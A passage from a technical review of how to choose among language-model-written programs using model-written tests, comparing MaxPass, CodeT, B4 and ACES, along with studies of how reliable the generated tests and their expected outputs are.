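The result also depends heavily on how often wrong programs pass wrong tests. If that probability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a wrong program would pass 9.9 tests on average, more than a correct one. By the exact calculation, it would tie or beat the correct program about 70% of the time, and adding more tests of the same kind would make this more likely. Wrong programs could pass wrong tests this often if a model misreads a task in the same way when it writes the programs and the tests.

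The decline is much weaker with real candidates. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 20 to 200 and kept the share of correct programs fixed, the accuracy of MaxPass fell only from 70.8% to 68.6% on MBPP and stayed about the same on HumanEval. This is probably because a model's wrong programs often repeat the same few mistakes. The number of distinct rows in the pass matrix then grows far less than tenfold, which leaves fewer chances for a wrong program to score high by chance.

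MaxPass can still do worse than choosing a candidate at random. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in 13 combinations of model and benchmark, using only tasks that had both correct and wrong candidates. MaxPass did better in 11 of them. With Codex on HumanEval, for example, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 57.8%. In the other two, also on HumanEval, it lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 28.6% with CodeGen and from 65.3% to 58.2% with DeepSeek-Coder. Sun and colleagues found a similar loss on LeetCode problems, where MaxPass lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 20.7% to 17.1%.

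### Tests that repeat one another

All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether a program is correct, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on another. *CVeDRL* makes a similar assumption when it calculates how many test suites a system needs to choose reliably. In practice, tests often overlap. A sorting function that handles [3, 1, 2] will almost certainly handle [6, 4, 5], so the second test adds very little information.

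Copying every test ten times multiplies every score by ten and leaves the order unchanged, but putting the larger number of tests into the bound would wrongly give a far stronger guarantee. Counting partly overlapping tests as independent also overstates the guarantee. If the contributions of any two tests to a program's lead have a correlation of ρ, then m tests reduce the effect of luck only as much as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tests would. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred tests are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more tests can never raise that number above ten.

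Repeating only some of the tests can change which program wins. In the matrix above, one extra copy of test 1 would give programs 1, 2 and 3 four passes each, and a second would put the correct programs ahead, five to four. An extra copy of test 4 would increase program 3's lead. MaxPass's choice therefore depends partly on which tests their author happened to repeat. Methods that weight the tests or group the programs can reduce this dependence.

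Evidence on how much real test results overlap is mixed. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* found that wrong programs from two small models tended to fail CodeContests tests broadly, so any one test was about as effective as any other. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote during training, in groups where the scores differed, and found that 47.2% of them passed some tests and failed others. If the tests had all repeated one another, every program would have passed either all of them or none.

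### Ties

In the exact calculation for 9 correct and 21 wrong tests, a given wrong program ties with the correct ones 5.1% of the time and overtakes them 3.5% of the time, so ties account for more than half of the errors. A tie can still lead to a right answer. If two correct programs and one wrong one share first place, a random choice among them is right two times out of three.

If every test is correct but weak, many candidates tie by passing them all, and MaxPass picks one of them at random. Its accuracy then equals the precision of a pass, which is the share of passing candidates that are correct. Only a test that some of the tied candidates fail can improve it.

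Studies have to state how they treat ties, because this can change the reported accuracy. Chen and colleagues count a tie with a wrong program as a failure in their theorems, while Sun and colleagues break ties at random. In a second constructed example from *ACES*, one correct and one wrong program tie for first place, each passing six of ten tests. On this task, MaxPass scores 0% if a tie counts as a failure and an average of 50% if the tie is broken at random.

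### Is a program that passes 90% of the tests nearly correct?

MaxPass uses the share of tests a program passes only to rank it against other programs for the same task. Some researchers also use this share to measure quality. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the average share alongside pass@1 and describes this average as capturing "the degree of code correctness".

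Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the share of tests a program passes is an unreliable measure of how close it is to being correct. A program that takes a shortcut can pass most tests, while one that needs only a small repair may fail most of them. Suppose 90% of the tests for a yes-or-no problem expect "NO". A program that always prints "NO" passes 90% of them. A program that has the right algorithm but prints "No" and "Yes" instead of "NO" and "YES" passes none, although fixing it would take seconds.

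They also compared two rewards in training, one giving partial credit for the share of tests passed and the other giving credit only for passing every test. If the share of tests passed measured progress well, the more detailed reward should have produced better models, but it didn't do so reliably. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached a pass@1 of 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without it, while Qwen3-4B reached 44.2% with it and 46.4% without it. This evidence is indirect, since the outcome also depends on the training method.

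Shares from different tasks are hard to compare because some tests pass before anyone has written any code. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026), a study in which models rebuild missing parts of software projects, corrects for this. It counts the passes with the missing part left empty (the floor) and with the original code (the ceiling). The score is

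(passes − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

limited to values between 0 and 1. If 30 tests pass with nothing implemented and 95 pass with the original, a program that passes 56 tests scores 40%. The correction can't put a worse-scoring candidate ahead of a better one on the same task, because it treats all their pass counts alike. It mainly affects averages across tasks.

The share of tests a program passes can be a good score for choosing among programs, even if it is a poor measure of the work left to do. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, had models write ten programs and ten test suites for each task. They compared a "hard" version of MaxPass, which counts the suites a program passes completely, with a "soft" version, which averages the share of tests passed in each suite. Raising each share to a power before averaging gives rules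 between the two. A suite with nine passes out of ten counts as 0.9 in the soft version, 0.35 with a power of 10, and zero in the hard version.

The soft version usually chose better. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on quantum-programming tasks, a random choice was right 42.0% of the time, the hard version 48.5% and the soft version 54.1%. When a suite contains one wrong test, correct programs lose all credit for the suite under the hard version, but only the credit for that test under the soft version.

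Menet and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as the square of a score's average divided by its variance. But this ratio doesn't show whether a score separates correct programs from wrong ones. A score of 0.9 for every program would have an infinite ratio but be useless for choosing. In their tests with Qwen3-235B, another open model, the hard score correlated slightly better with true correctness on the same benchmark, at 0.73 compared with 0.70. The correlation covers all the programs, whereas selection depends only on which one ranks first, so a score with a slightly lower correlation can still lead to better choices.

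## How reliable are tests written by a language model?

A user who asks a model for a new program usually has no test suite for it, so a system that chooses among candidates has to generate the tests too. To write a useful test, the system must choose an input that a wrong program would handle incorrectly and predict what a correct program would return. Benchmark builders can get the correct output by running a reference solution, but users generally don't have one, since they are asking the model to write the program.

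### Choosing the input and predicting the output

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the next palindrome after a given number. The buggy version is right only for multiples of 10. The input 120 doesn't expose the bug, because the program correctly returns 121. The input 123 exposes it, but the test is useful only if whoever writes it works out that the answer is 131.

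The UTGen paper measured both jobs on 170 MBPP programs with bugs subtle enough that each program still passed at least half of the extended tests. In the first version, the model was given only the task. In the second, it was also given the buggy program and told to write a test that the program would fail. The third version used a model trained with UTGen, the paper's own method.

| Model | What the test writer saw | Input exposes the bug | Expected output is right | Both |
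|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Task only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Task and buggy program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with UTGen training | Task and buggy program | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Task only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Task and buggy program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with UTGen training | Task and buggy program | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |
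| GPT-4o | Task only | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | Task and buggy program | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

When the untrained 7B model was shown the buggy program, it found more inputs that exposed the bug but predicted fewer outputs correctly, so the share of tests with both a revealing input and a correct output hardly changed. Inputs that expose subtle bugs tend to be edge cases, and their correct outputs are harder to work out. This trade-off was mostly absent in the larger models, although Prasad and colleagues present it as general. The 32B model and GPT-4o found twice as many revealing inputs with no loss of output accuracy, but only a third of GPT-4o's tests had both a revealing input and a correct output.

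To create training data for UTGen, a model introduces a bug into a correct program and proposes test inputs. The system keeps the inputs for which the two programs give different outputs, and uses the correct program's output as the expected one. The model then writes an explanation of that output. Fine-tuning on these examples trains a model both to find inputs that reveal bugs and to predict the correct outputs.

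When the trained model writes tests for new programs, it predicts each output eight times, and the system keeps the most common answer if it has enough votes. In a debugging experiment with the 7B model, removing this vote cut the share of programs that ended up correct from 37.5% to 26.2% with UTGen's tests, and from 34.8% to 30.8% with tests written from the task alone. Without the vote, UTGen's harder tests were less useful than the easier ones written from the task alone.

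For best-of-10 selection, the system wrote three tests for each of the ten candidates, pooled the tests and applied MaxPass. The comparison included a reward model, which scores programs from their code.

| Selection method | Llama 3 8B, HumanEval+ | Llama 3 8B, MBPP+ | Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5 7B, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program, no selection | 54.4% | 56.0% | 81.6% | 65.1% |
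| Reward model | 60.8% | 59.5% | 83.5% | 66.7% |
| Tests from the task only | 61.4% | 58.9% | 85.4% | 68.8% |
| Tests from the task and each candidate | 63.3% | 60.0% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| UTGen tests | 65.1% | 61.6% | 88.0% | 70.1% |

Selecting a program with UTGen tests raised accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points over generating a single program. The lead over selection with ordinary generated tests is small. On HumanEval+ it is 2.5 points, or about four tasks. Tests with many wrong outputs can still help, because a test that every candidate fails doesn't change which one MaxPass selects.

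### Invalid inputs and outputs chosen by vote

Models also write test inputs that the task doesn't allow. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, found that 40.10% of inputs were invalid when a model wrote them directly from the stated constraints. The model could write valid pairs of integers but struggled with inputs such as a square matrix whose rows must increase. Their tool, TrickCatcher, prompts the model for a short program that generates inputs within the constraints, and far more of these inputs were valid.

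A system can choose the expected output for each test by running several model-written solutions on the input and taking the most common result. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build training data for contest programming. With eight solutions per problem, the vote gave the right output 94.7% of the time on TACO. If errors were independent, all the outputs in a suite of 20 tests would be right only 34% of the time. Errors probably cluster on hard problems, which would leave more suites free of errors.

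The error rate was higher on the problems that a model had invented for X-Coder. People checked a random sample of 150 tasks and found that 87.3% of the voted labels were right. They also judged that one task in ten was not well defined, and voting can't reliably find the intended answer to such a task.

Voting removes scattered errors but reinforces common ones. Suppose each solution has a 60% chance of containing the same misreading and is otherwise right. A single solution then gives the wrong output 60% of the time, a majority of nine does 73% of the time, and a majority of 25 does 85% of the time.

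TrickCatcher faces this problem because it creates its extra solutions by prompting a model to repair the program under test. In one example, the task is to check whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order, but the program only checks that they add up to 17. It answers "YES" to 5, 4 and 8, and so does any repaired version that still checks only the sum. TrickCatcher ignores the versions that agree with the original program and takes the most common answer among the rest. This is useful for finding bugs in one suspect program, but it would be a poor way to grade candidates, because a single faulty repair is enough to produce a test that a correct program fails.

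### How many wrong programs do generated tests catch?

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built TC-Bench from 877 contest problems and 9,347 wrong human submissions. They counted a generated test as valid if eight known correct programs all passed it. They then measured what share of the wrong programs failed at least one valid test.

| Source of the expected output | Claude Sonnet 4: valid tests | Claude Sonnet 4: wrong programs caught | GPT-4o: valid tests | GPT-4o: wrong programs caught |
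|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts it | 32.9% | 23.7% | 42.4% | 29.2% |
| Vote among the model's own solutions | 64.7% | 36.0% | 50.9% | 26.7% |
| Slow but simple solution by the model | 32.1% | 30.8% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Known correct program (LiveCodeBench method) | 55.5% | 62.1% | 68.5% | 57.6% |
| Known correct program (HardTests method) | 71.6% | 63.0% | 47.7% | 50.6% |

Voting almost doubled the share of valid tests from Claude Sonnet 4, but those tests still missed nearly two thirds of the wrong programs. A suite can have many valid tests because the tests are easy. In practice, the first three methods would do worse than they do in the table, because a user has no correct programs to check the tests against and so can't remove the invalid ones.

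The scores are low partly because of how carefully Luo and colleagues selected the incorrect programs. They first removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests. They then wrote each remaining program as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each official test it failed, and looked for a small set of rows that could be added and subtracted to produce all the others. The number of rows in such a set is the rank of the table. Many such sets exist, so they searched for one whose programs differed as much as possible in which tests they failed.

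The rank also limits how many tests are necessary. If the rank is R, some R columns determine all the others in the same way. A program that passes those R tests has zeros in their columns and therefore in every other column too. So those R official tests catch every wrong program that the full official suite catches.

Test suites score much higher on an unfiltered set of wrong programs because most of those programs have the same few bugs. Suppose 95 of 100 wrong programs share one obvious bug and the other five each have a different rare one. A suite that detects only the obvious bug catches 95% of the programs but only one of the six bugs. On 100 problems, the LiveCodeBench method with a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 caught nearly all of the unfiltered programs but only a little over half of the selected ones.

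Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. The false-pass rate β is an average over the programs a model writes, so common mistakes should count more than rare ones. A selected set is better for comparing test writers. It also matters for MaxPass, where a single wrong candidate with a rare bug can win.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* introduces TCGBench, a collection of 1,840 contest problems with about 37 wrong submissions per problem, kept without this kind of selection. Even there, 50 tests written directly by a model often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs. On 270 recent problems, tests that paired random inputs with a correct program's outputs caught 81.1%. SAGA, a method that also gives the model correct human solutions and pairs of failed and corrected submissions, caught 90.6%.

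Yet SAGA's test suites caught every known wrong program on only 32.6% of the problems. If the misses were independent, the figure would be about 2%, given about 41 wrong programs per problem, so the misses must cluster on certain problems.

Adding more random inputs helps less and less because the tests overlap. If a test exposes a wrong program with probability p and the tests have an average correlation of ρ, the detection rate can reach at most approximately 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.1, that limit is about 89%, however many tests are added. The same research team took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to the website LeetCode, which rejected 20% of them on medium problems and 40% on hard ones.

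The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, TCGCoder-7B, on SAGA's output for 15,000 problems. The trained model's test suites caught 89.4% of the wrong programs, compared with 79.8% when the base model followed SAGA's instructions without this training. These figures measure how well the models chose test inputs, since a correct program supplied the expected outputs. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that a small model can learn both to choose inputs and to work out the expected outputs, because their trained model used its own tests to choose among programs.

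### When the program and the test share a mistake

Suppose a task asks for the number of days from one date to another, "counting both". A model overlooks "counting both", so its program returns 4 for 1 March to 5 March. If it makes the same mistake when it writes a test, the test expects 4. The wrong program then gets a false pass, and a correct program, which returns 5, gets a false failure.

A model can also copy a mistake from the program it is testing. In 2024, Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave 11 models a task description with either correct or incorrect code (*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*). On HumanEval, 80.4% of the tests were right when the code was correct, but 57.1% were right when it was incorrect. The share of bugs detected fell from 87.4% to 75.0%. On 41 bugs from real projects, it fell from 13.5% to 7.1%.

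That study also treated every test that passed on buggy code as a sign that the code had misled the model. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* shows that this is too broad, because 94% of such tests also pass on the repaired code. The newer study calls a test "misguided" only if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one, and "effective" if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the repaired one. It covers 318 Java methods with real bugs and 11 models, mostly from 2025, and it ran two of the models both with and without reasoning.

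| What the test writer saw | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Model's description of the buggy code, without the code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| The same, after the model looked for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Model's description together with the buggy code | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% |

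Most tests gave the same result on the buggy and repaired versions. When the model had been shown the buggy code, 57% of the tests that distinguished the two passed on the buggy version and failed on the repaired one. MaxPass would tend to pick the wrong program from such a pair. The share was 64% for reasoning models and 46% for the others. Reasoning models also wrote the most effective tests when they were shown repaired code, so they seem to follow the code they are given more closely than other models do.

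Replacing the code with a description helped because it separated the method's purpose from its faulty details. When the model looked for bugs first, the share of distinguishing tests that favoured the buggy version fell to 28%, but the share of tests that failed on both versions rose slightly, from about 16% to 18%. Adding the description without removing the code helped very little.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied a case closer to everyday use, where a model writes a program and then writes tests for it in the same conversation. They used five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept only wrong programs that passed at least half of the benchmark's tests. Tests written after the faulty program detected about 14% of the bugs, while tests written from the task alone detected 25%. Telling the models to reason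 step by step or to check the tests produced more tests but didn't close the gap.

The difference seems to come from the expected outputs. Tests written from the task alone caught more bugs than the others because they more often expected the right result, even though they were often less likely to reach the faulty behaviour. A system might therefore do better if it showed the model the code when the model chose an input but hid it when the model predicted the output, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not test this.

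Some tools made the problem worse by discarding tests that failed. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) ran three tools on 287 buggy student programs. CoverAgent and CoverUp kept only tests that passed on the buggy program, so they discarded any test that exposed the bug. In the end, 171 of CoverAgent's 287 final suites and 62 of CoverUp's 91 accepted the buggy program and rejected the reference solution. GitHub Copilot, which did no filtering, produced only 12 such suites out of 287, and 194 of its suites exposed the bug.

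Such filtering makes sense for mature software, where the aim is to preserve existing behaviour. In best-of-n selection, it would favour whichever candidate the tool used as its filter.

### Would a stronger or different model help?

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had six models write tests for the same 48 programs, 18 correct and 30 wrong, written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each test writer saw either a short task description with a reminder to cover edge cases or a full list of rules. The table converts their results into the true-pass rate α and the false-pass rate β.

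| Test writer | α, short description | β, short description | α, full rules | β, full rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 27% | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 20% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 33% | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

When GPT-4o-mini had only the short description, its tests passed a larger share of the wrong programs than of the correct ones, so passing was evidence that a program was wrong. GPT-5.5 predicted 90% of the outputs correctly, but with about five tests per task, its suites rejected more than half of the correct programs. Claude Opus 4.8's tests had no wrong expected outputs but missed half of the bugs.

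Better information about the task helped more consistently than a stronger model, partly because the rules state requirements that the short descriptions leave out, and many of the programs violated only those requirements. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own list of rules from the short description, its tests caught 47% of the bugs. Prompting it to concentrate on errors and boundary cases raised this to 100%, but the tests then rejected a third of the correct programs because the model had invented some of the rules.

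These rates are rough. All 18 correct programs come from three tasks, and all 30 wrong ones come from five others. A bug also counts as caught when the test that fails is itself wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 wrong programs here but only 18 in the main experiment. The two runs used the same kind of prompt but different connections to the model.

On HumanEval, where the descriptions are much clearer, tests by three Claude models still rejected 38 of the 202 correct programs the same models had written, or 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote only five wrong programs between them, and their own tests caught none of them. GPT-5.3-codex's tests caught all six of its wrong programs. There are too few wrong programs to tell whether the Claude tests missed theirs because of shared misreadings or poorly chosen inputs.

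Evidence that a different model would make a better tester is weak. In the comparison of six test writers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught more wrong programs than any of the GPT models, although it had written half of the programs itself. Huang and colleagues found that models were less easily misled by their own code. Neither result rules out that a program and its tests share a misreading of the task. A direct experiment would have several models write tests for one another's wrong programs, seeing only the task, and compare how often the tests expect the same wrong output that the program returns.

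## Can unreliable programs and unreliable tests check each other?

A developer could check a generated test by running it on a correct program, or check a generated program by running correct tests on it. A system that has only generated programs and generated tests can do neither, because it would need to know which programs are correct to judge the tests, and which tests are correct to judge the programs.

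Several selection methods try to avoid this circularity by looking for agreement between programs and tests. Correct programs pass correct tests, so the two should agree in the pass matrix. Wrong programs and wrong tests should agree less often, provided their mistakes are scattered. The methods measure agreement differently, but all rely on that condition.

### Counting programs and tests together

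*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model to write both the programs and the tests. It runs every program on every test and groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, and CodeT returns any program from the highest-scoring group.

In the earlier example with four programs and five tests, MaxPass chose the wrong third program. CodeT chooses correctly, but only just:

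| Row of the pass matrix | Programs | Tests passed | CodeT score | Score after adding a copy of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 (correct) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 01111 (wrong) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 00110 (wrong) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the model writes the wrong third program twice instead of once, that group gets 8 points and wins.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same set of tests by chance. With 100 programs per task from code-davinci-002, then OpenAI's strongest Codex model, CodeT raised pass@1 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP. Grouping programs by their outputs and picking the largest group, as AlphaCode did, reached only 55.1% on HumanEval. On CodeContests, with 1,000 programs per problem, CodeT raised pass@1 from 0.7% to 2.1%, although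 13.9% of the problems had at least one program that passed the official tests.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to tests, using their agreement with programs to decide which generated tests to keep.

### When more candidates help CodeT

MaxPass can get worse as wrong candidates accumulate, because each one could get a high score by luck. CodeT is less exposed to this because a single lucky program forms a group of one. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where the tests stay fixed and the number of candidates grows.

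Let r again be the share of correct programs, and let y be the number of tests they pass. Let q be the share of candidates with one particular wrong row and z the number of tests those candidates pass. Among N candidates, the correct group has about rN programs and the wrong group about qN, so their scores approach rNy and qNz. With enough candidates, CodeT almost certainly prefers the correct group if

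r · y > q · z,

and almost certainly prefers the wrong one if the inequality points the other way. For example, if 20% of the candidates are correct and pass 9 tests, while 15% share a misreading and pass 13, then 1,000 candidates give the correct group about 1,800 points and the misreading about 1,950. Drawing more candidates only makes the wrong choice more certain.

This is very unlikely if wrong programs err independently on each test. In the simulation described earlier, with 9 correct tests and 21 wrong ones, the most dangerous pattern of test results from wrong programs is so rare that, with enough candidates, CodeT would succeed even if only one program in 9,000 were correct. The danger comes from mistakes that many programs share. With few candidates, CodeT can also fail because one or two correct programs are too small a group to stand out.

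### Turning agreement into a probability

CodeT's product is a rule of thumb. B4, the method of Chen, Hong and colleagues, instead treats each group as the hypothesis that its programs and the tests they pass are correct, and that all other programs and tests are wrong. It then calculates how well each hypothesis explains the whole pass matrix.

The calculation needs three assumptions:

- All correct programs pass exactly the same tests, and those are the correct tests.
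- The correctness of the programs and the correctness of the tests are independent of each other.
- Whether a wrong program passes a test depends only on whether that test is correct, apart from chance.

Under a given hypothesis, the results of the correct programs are certain, and only the results of the wrong ones are random. If a wrong program passes a correct test with probability t, then a particular sequence of p passes and f failures has probability t^p · (1 − t)^f. Since t is unknown, B4 averages this probability over all values of t from 0 to 1. The average is the Beta function B(p + 1, f + 1), where B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)! for whole numbers. For three passes and three failures, the average is 1/140.

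The full score multiplies four such functions:

B(p₁ + 1, f₁ + 1) · B(p₀ + 1, f₀ + h) · B(x + g, N − x + 1) · B(y + g, M − y + 1).

Here the group has x of the N programs and passes y of the M tests. The other programs have p₁ passes and f₁ failures on those y tests, and p₀ passes and f₀ failures on the tests that the group fails. The user chooses a large h if they believe that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and a large g to favour large groups, as CodeT does.

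With h and g both set to 10, B4 scores the correct group in the example at 1.20 × 10⁻¹², about ten times higher than program 3, which is wrong and scores 1.15 × 10⁻¹³. But if the matrix contains a second copy of program 3, B4 scores the wrong pair about 38 times higher than the correct group, so it fails in the same way as CodeT.

The choice also depends on the settings. With h = 10,000 and g = 1,000, one of the combinations used in the benchmark experiments, the formula favors program 3, which is wrong, by a factor of about 58, even in the original matrix. If programs 1 and 2 are correct, the other programs passed wrong tests three times, but if program 3 is correct, this happened only twice. A large h makes the extra pass count heavily against the first explanation. The example has only five tests, compared with 50 or 100 in the experiments, so it doesn't predict benchmark results, but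 it shows that a prior belief can decide between two explanations of the same data.

The next table gives pass@1 on tasks that had both correct and wrong candidates. The column for B4 covers three settings of h.

| Model and benchmark | Random choice | MaxPass | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5% | 28.6% | 44.8% | 51.5% | 56.8–58.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 65.3% | 58.2% | 80.4% | 79.2% | 78.5–80.5% |
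| Codex, MBPP | 55.1% | 70.5% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 80.8–81.9% |
| Codex, APPS competition problems | 7.9% | 16.8% | 3.1% | 17.3% | 23.1–25.2% |

B4's advantage over CodeT was largest on hard problems. It may be slightly inflated, because Chen, Hong and colleagues chose g after comparing results on the same benchmarks. Menet and colleagues found that the soft version of MaxPass, a simpler rule, did better than B4.

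### Would more exact arithmetic help?

B4 simplifies by treating the programs in a group as either all correct or all wrong. Its own assumptions also allow mixed groups, in which a wrong program happens to pass the same tests as the correct ones. In *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, Cai (2026) derives the exact probability that each candidate is correct by summing over every possible combination of correct and wrong programs in its group.

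The exact calculation made no difference in practice. Cai compared it with B4's shortcut on 807 matrices from earlier projects, using the three standard settings, and both picked the same candidates in all 2,421 comparisons. They also agreed in all 4,035 comparisons on 1,345 matrices from another system, CoSPlay, which Cai selected before looking at any results.

Across a much wider range of 80 settings, the choice changed in 85 of 107,600 comparisons on the CoSPlay matrices. Four changes improved the expected result, five made it worse and 76 had no effect. B4's remaining errors on these matrices therefore come from its assumptions or the test results, so better arithmetic won't remove them.

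### Letting the other tests judge each test

ACES, by Sun and colleagues, looks for tests to trust, whereas CodeT and B4 look for a group of programs to trust. ACES hides one test and ranks the programs by their passes on the other tests. It then compares every program that passes the hidden test with every program that fails it, and records how often the passing program ranks higher, counting a tie as half. A result of 1/2 means the hidden test is unrelated to the ranking, and a higher result means it agrees with the other tests.

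This agreement is useful because of its link to δ, the difference between the pass rates of correct and wrong programs on the test. Let p be the share of all programs that pass the hidden test, and let A be the probability that the other tests rank a random correct program above a random wrong one. Sun and colleagues prove that

expected agreement − 1/2 = [r(1 − r) / (p(1 − p))] · (A − 1/2) · δ.

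The proof compares a program that passes the hidden test with one that fails it. The passing program is correct and the failing one wrong with probability rα(1 − r)(1 − β)/(p(1 − p)). The reverse has probability (1 − r)β · r(1 − α)/(p(1 − p)). The other tests rank the passing program higher with probability A in the first case and 1 − A in the second. If both programs are correct or both are wrong, neither has an advantage, so the probability is 1/2. Averaged over all cases, this probability therefore differs from 1/2 by A − 1/2 times the difference between the probabilities of the first two cases. Since α(1 − β) − β(1 − α) = α − β = δ, this gives the formula.

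One version of the method, ACES-C, multiplies each test's excess agreement by p(1 − p) to get a weight roughly proportional to δ. If the product is negative, the test gets zero weight. ACES-C then ranks the programs by the total weight of the tests they pass.

This works only if A is above 1/2. If the other tests rank wrong programs higher than correct ones, the sign flips, and ACES-C favors misleading tests and discards good ones. To rule this out, Sun and colleagues assume that the average δ over m tests exceeds 2√(ln 2/m), or about 0.07 for 500 tests. Individual tests can still be arbitrarily misleading. Most tasks met this condition.

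The four-program matrix fails the condition because its average δ is zero. ACES-C ignores test 3, which every program passes. It gives equal weight to tests 2 and 5 and none to tests 1 and 4. Program 3, which is wrong, passes both weighted tests and wins. Test 1 perfectly separates the correct programs from the wrong ones, but it gets no weight because program 3 leads on the other tests.

A second version, ACES-O, starts with equal weights and adjusts them in small steps, ranking the programs again after each step. As the ranking improves, a good test that looked bad at first can regain its weight. On 52 MBPP tasks where the average δ was zero or negative, ACES-O chose a correct program 16 times and ACES-C 9 times.

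Sun and colleagues compared the methods on the GPT-3.5-Turbo programs and tests described earlier:

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.4% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| Choice by similarity of outputs | 73.0% | 62.1% | 70.8% |
| CodeT | 78.1% | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| MaxPass | 80.5% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| ACES-C | 82.9% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| ACES-O | 84.15% | 74.39% | 72.4% |

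ACES-O beats MaxPass by six tasks on HumanEval and eight on HumanEval+. Part of this lead may come from tuning. ACES-O used a learning rate of 0.01 on HumanEval and 0.05 on HumanEval+, although the study used the same tasks and generated tests for both. The benchmarks differ only in their grading, and a real user wouldn't have the grades when choosing a learning rate. ACES-C has nothing to tune, so its gains are more reliable evidence, though they are smaller.

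Results with other models support this reading. On LeetCode problems with candidates from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, MaxPass chose a correct program 23.3% of the time, ACES-C 28.1% and ACES-O 21.5%. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a random choice was correct 20.7% of the time, ACES-C's choice 25.0% and ACES-O's 19.7%.

### Similar behaviour or identical behaviour?

CodeT and B4 put two programs in different groups if their results differ on even one test. Correct programs can differ when a task leaves some behaviour open. Suppose three correct programs have test results 11110, 11101 and 11011, where 1 is a pass, and two copies of a wrong program have 00111. Each correct program forms its own group and scores 1 program × 4 passed tests = 4, while the two wrong copies form a group that scores 2 × 3 = 6 and wins.

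Menet and colleagues propose a "soft" version of CodeT that counts similar programs as partial support. The similarity of two programs is the share of tests on which they get the same result. In the example, any two correct programs have a similarity of 0.6, and a correct and a wrong one have 0.4. A correct program's average similarity to all five programs, including itself, is 0.60, and a wrong program's is 0.64, so similarity alone would favour the wrong pair. The soft version multiplies this average by the share of tests passed, which gives 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the correct programs and 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.38 for the wrong ones, so it selects a correct program.

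Partial similarity is also a steadier measurement. Consider two programs that get the same result on a random test with probability μ, and compare them on m independent tests. The soft measure is the share of tests on which they agree, and the hard measure is 1 if they agree on all m tests and 0 otherwise. The signal-to-noise ratio, defined earlier, is

mμ/(1 − μ) for the soft measure, and μ^m/(1 − μ^m) for the hard one.

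If μ is 0.9 and m is 10, the soft ratio is 90 and the hard ratio is about 0.5. Under the hard measure, the two programs count as identical 35% of the time, so the groups depend heavily on which tests the model happened to write. Menet and colleagues prove that the soft ratio is always at least m² times the hard one.

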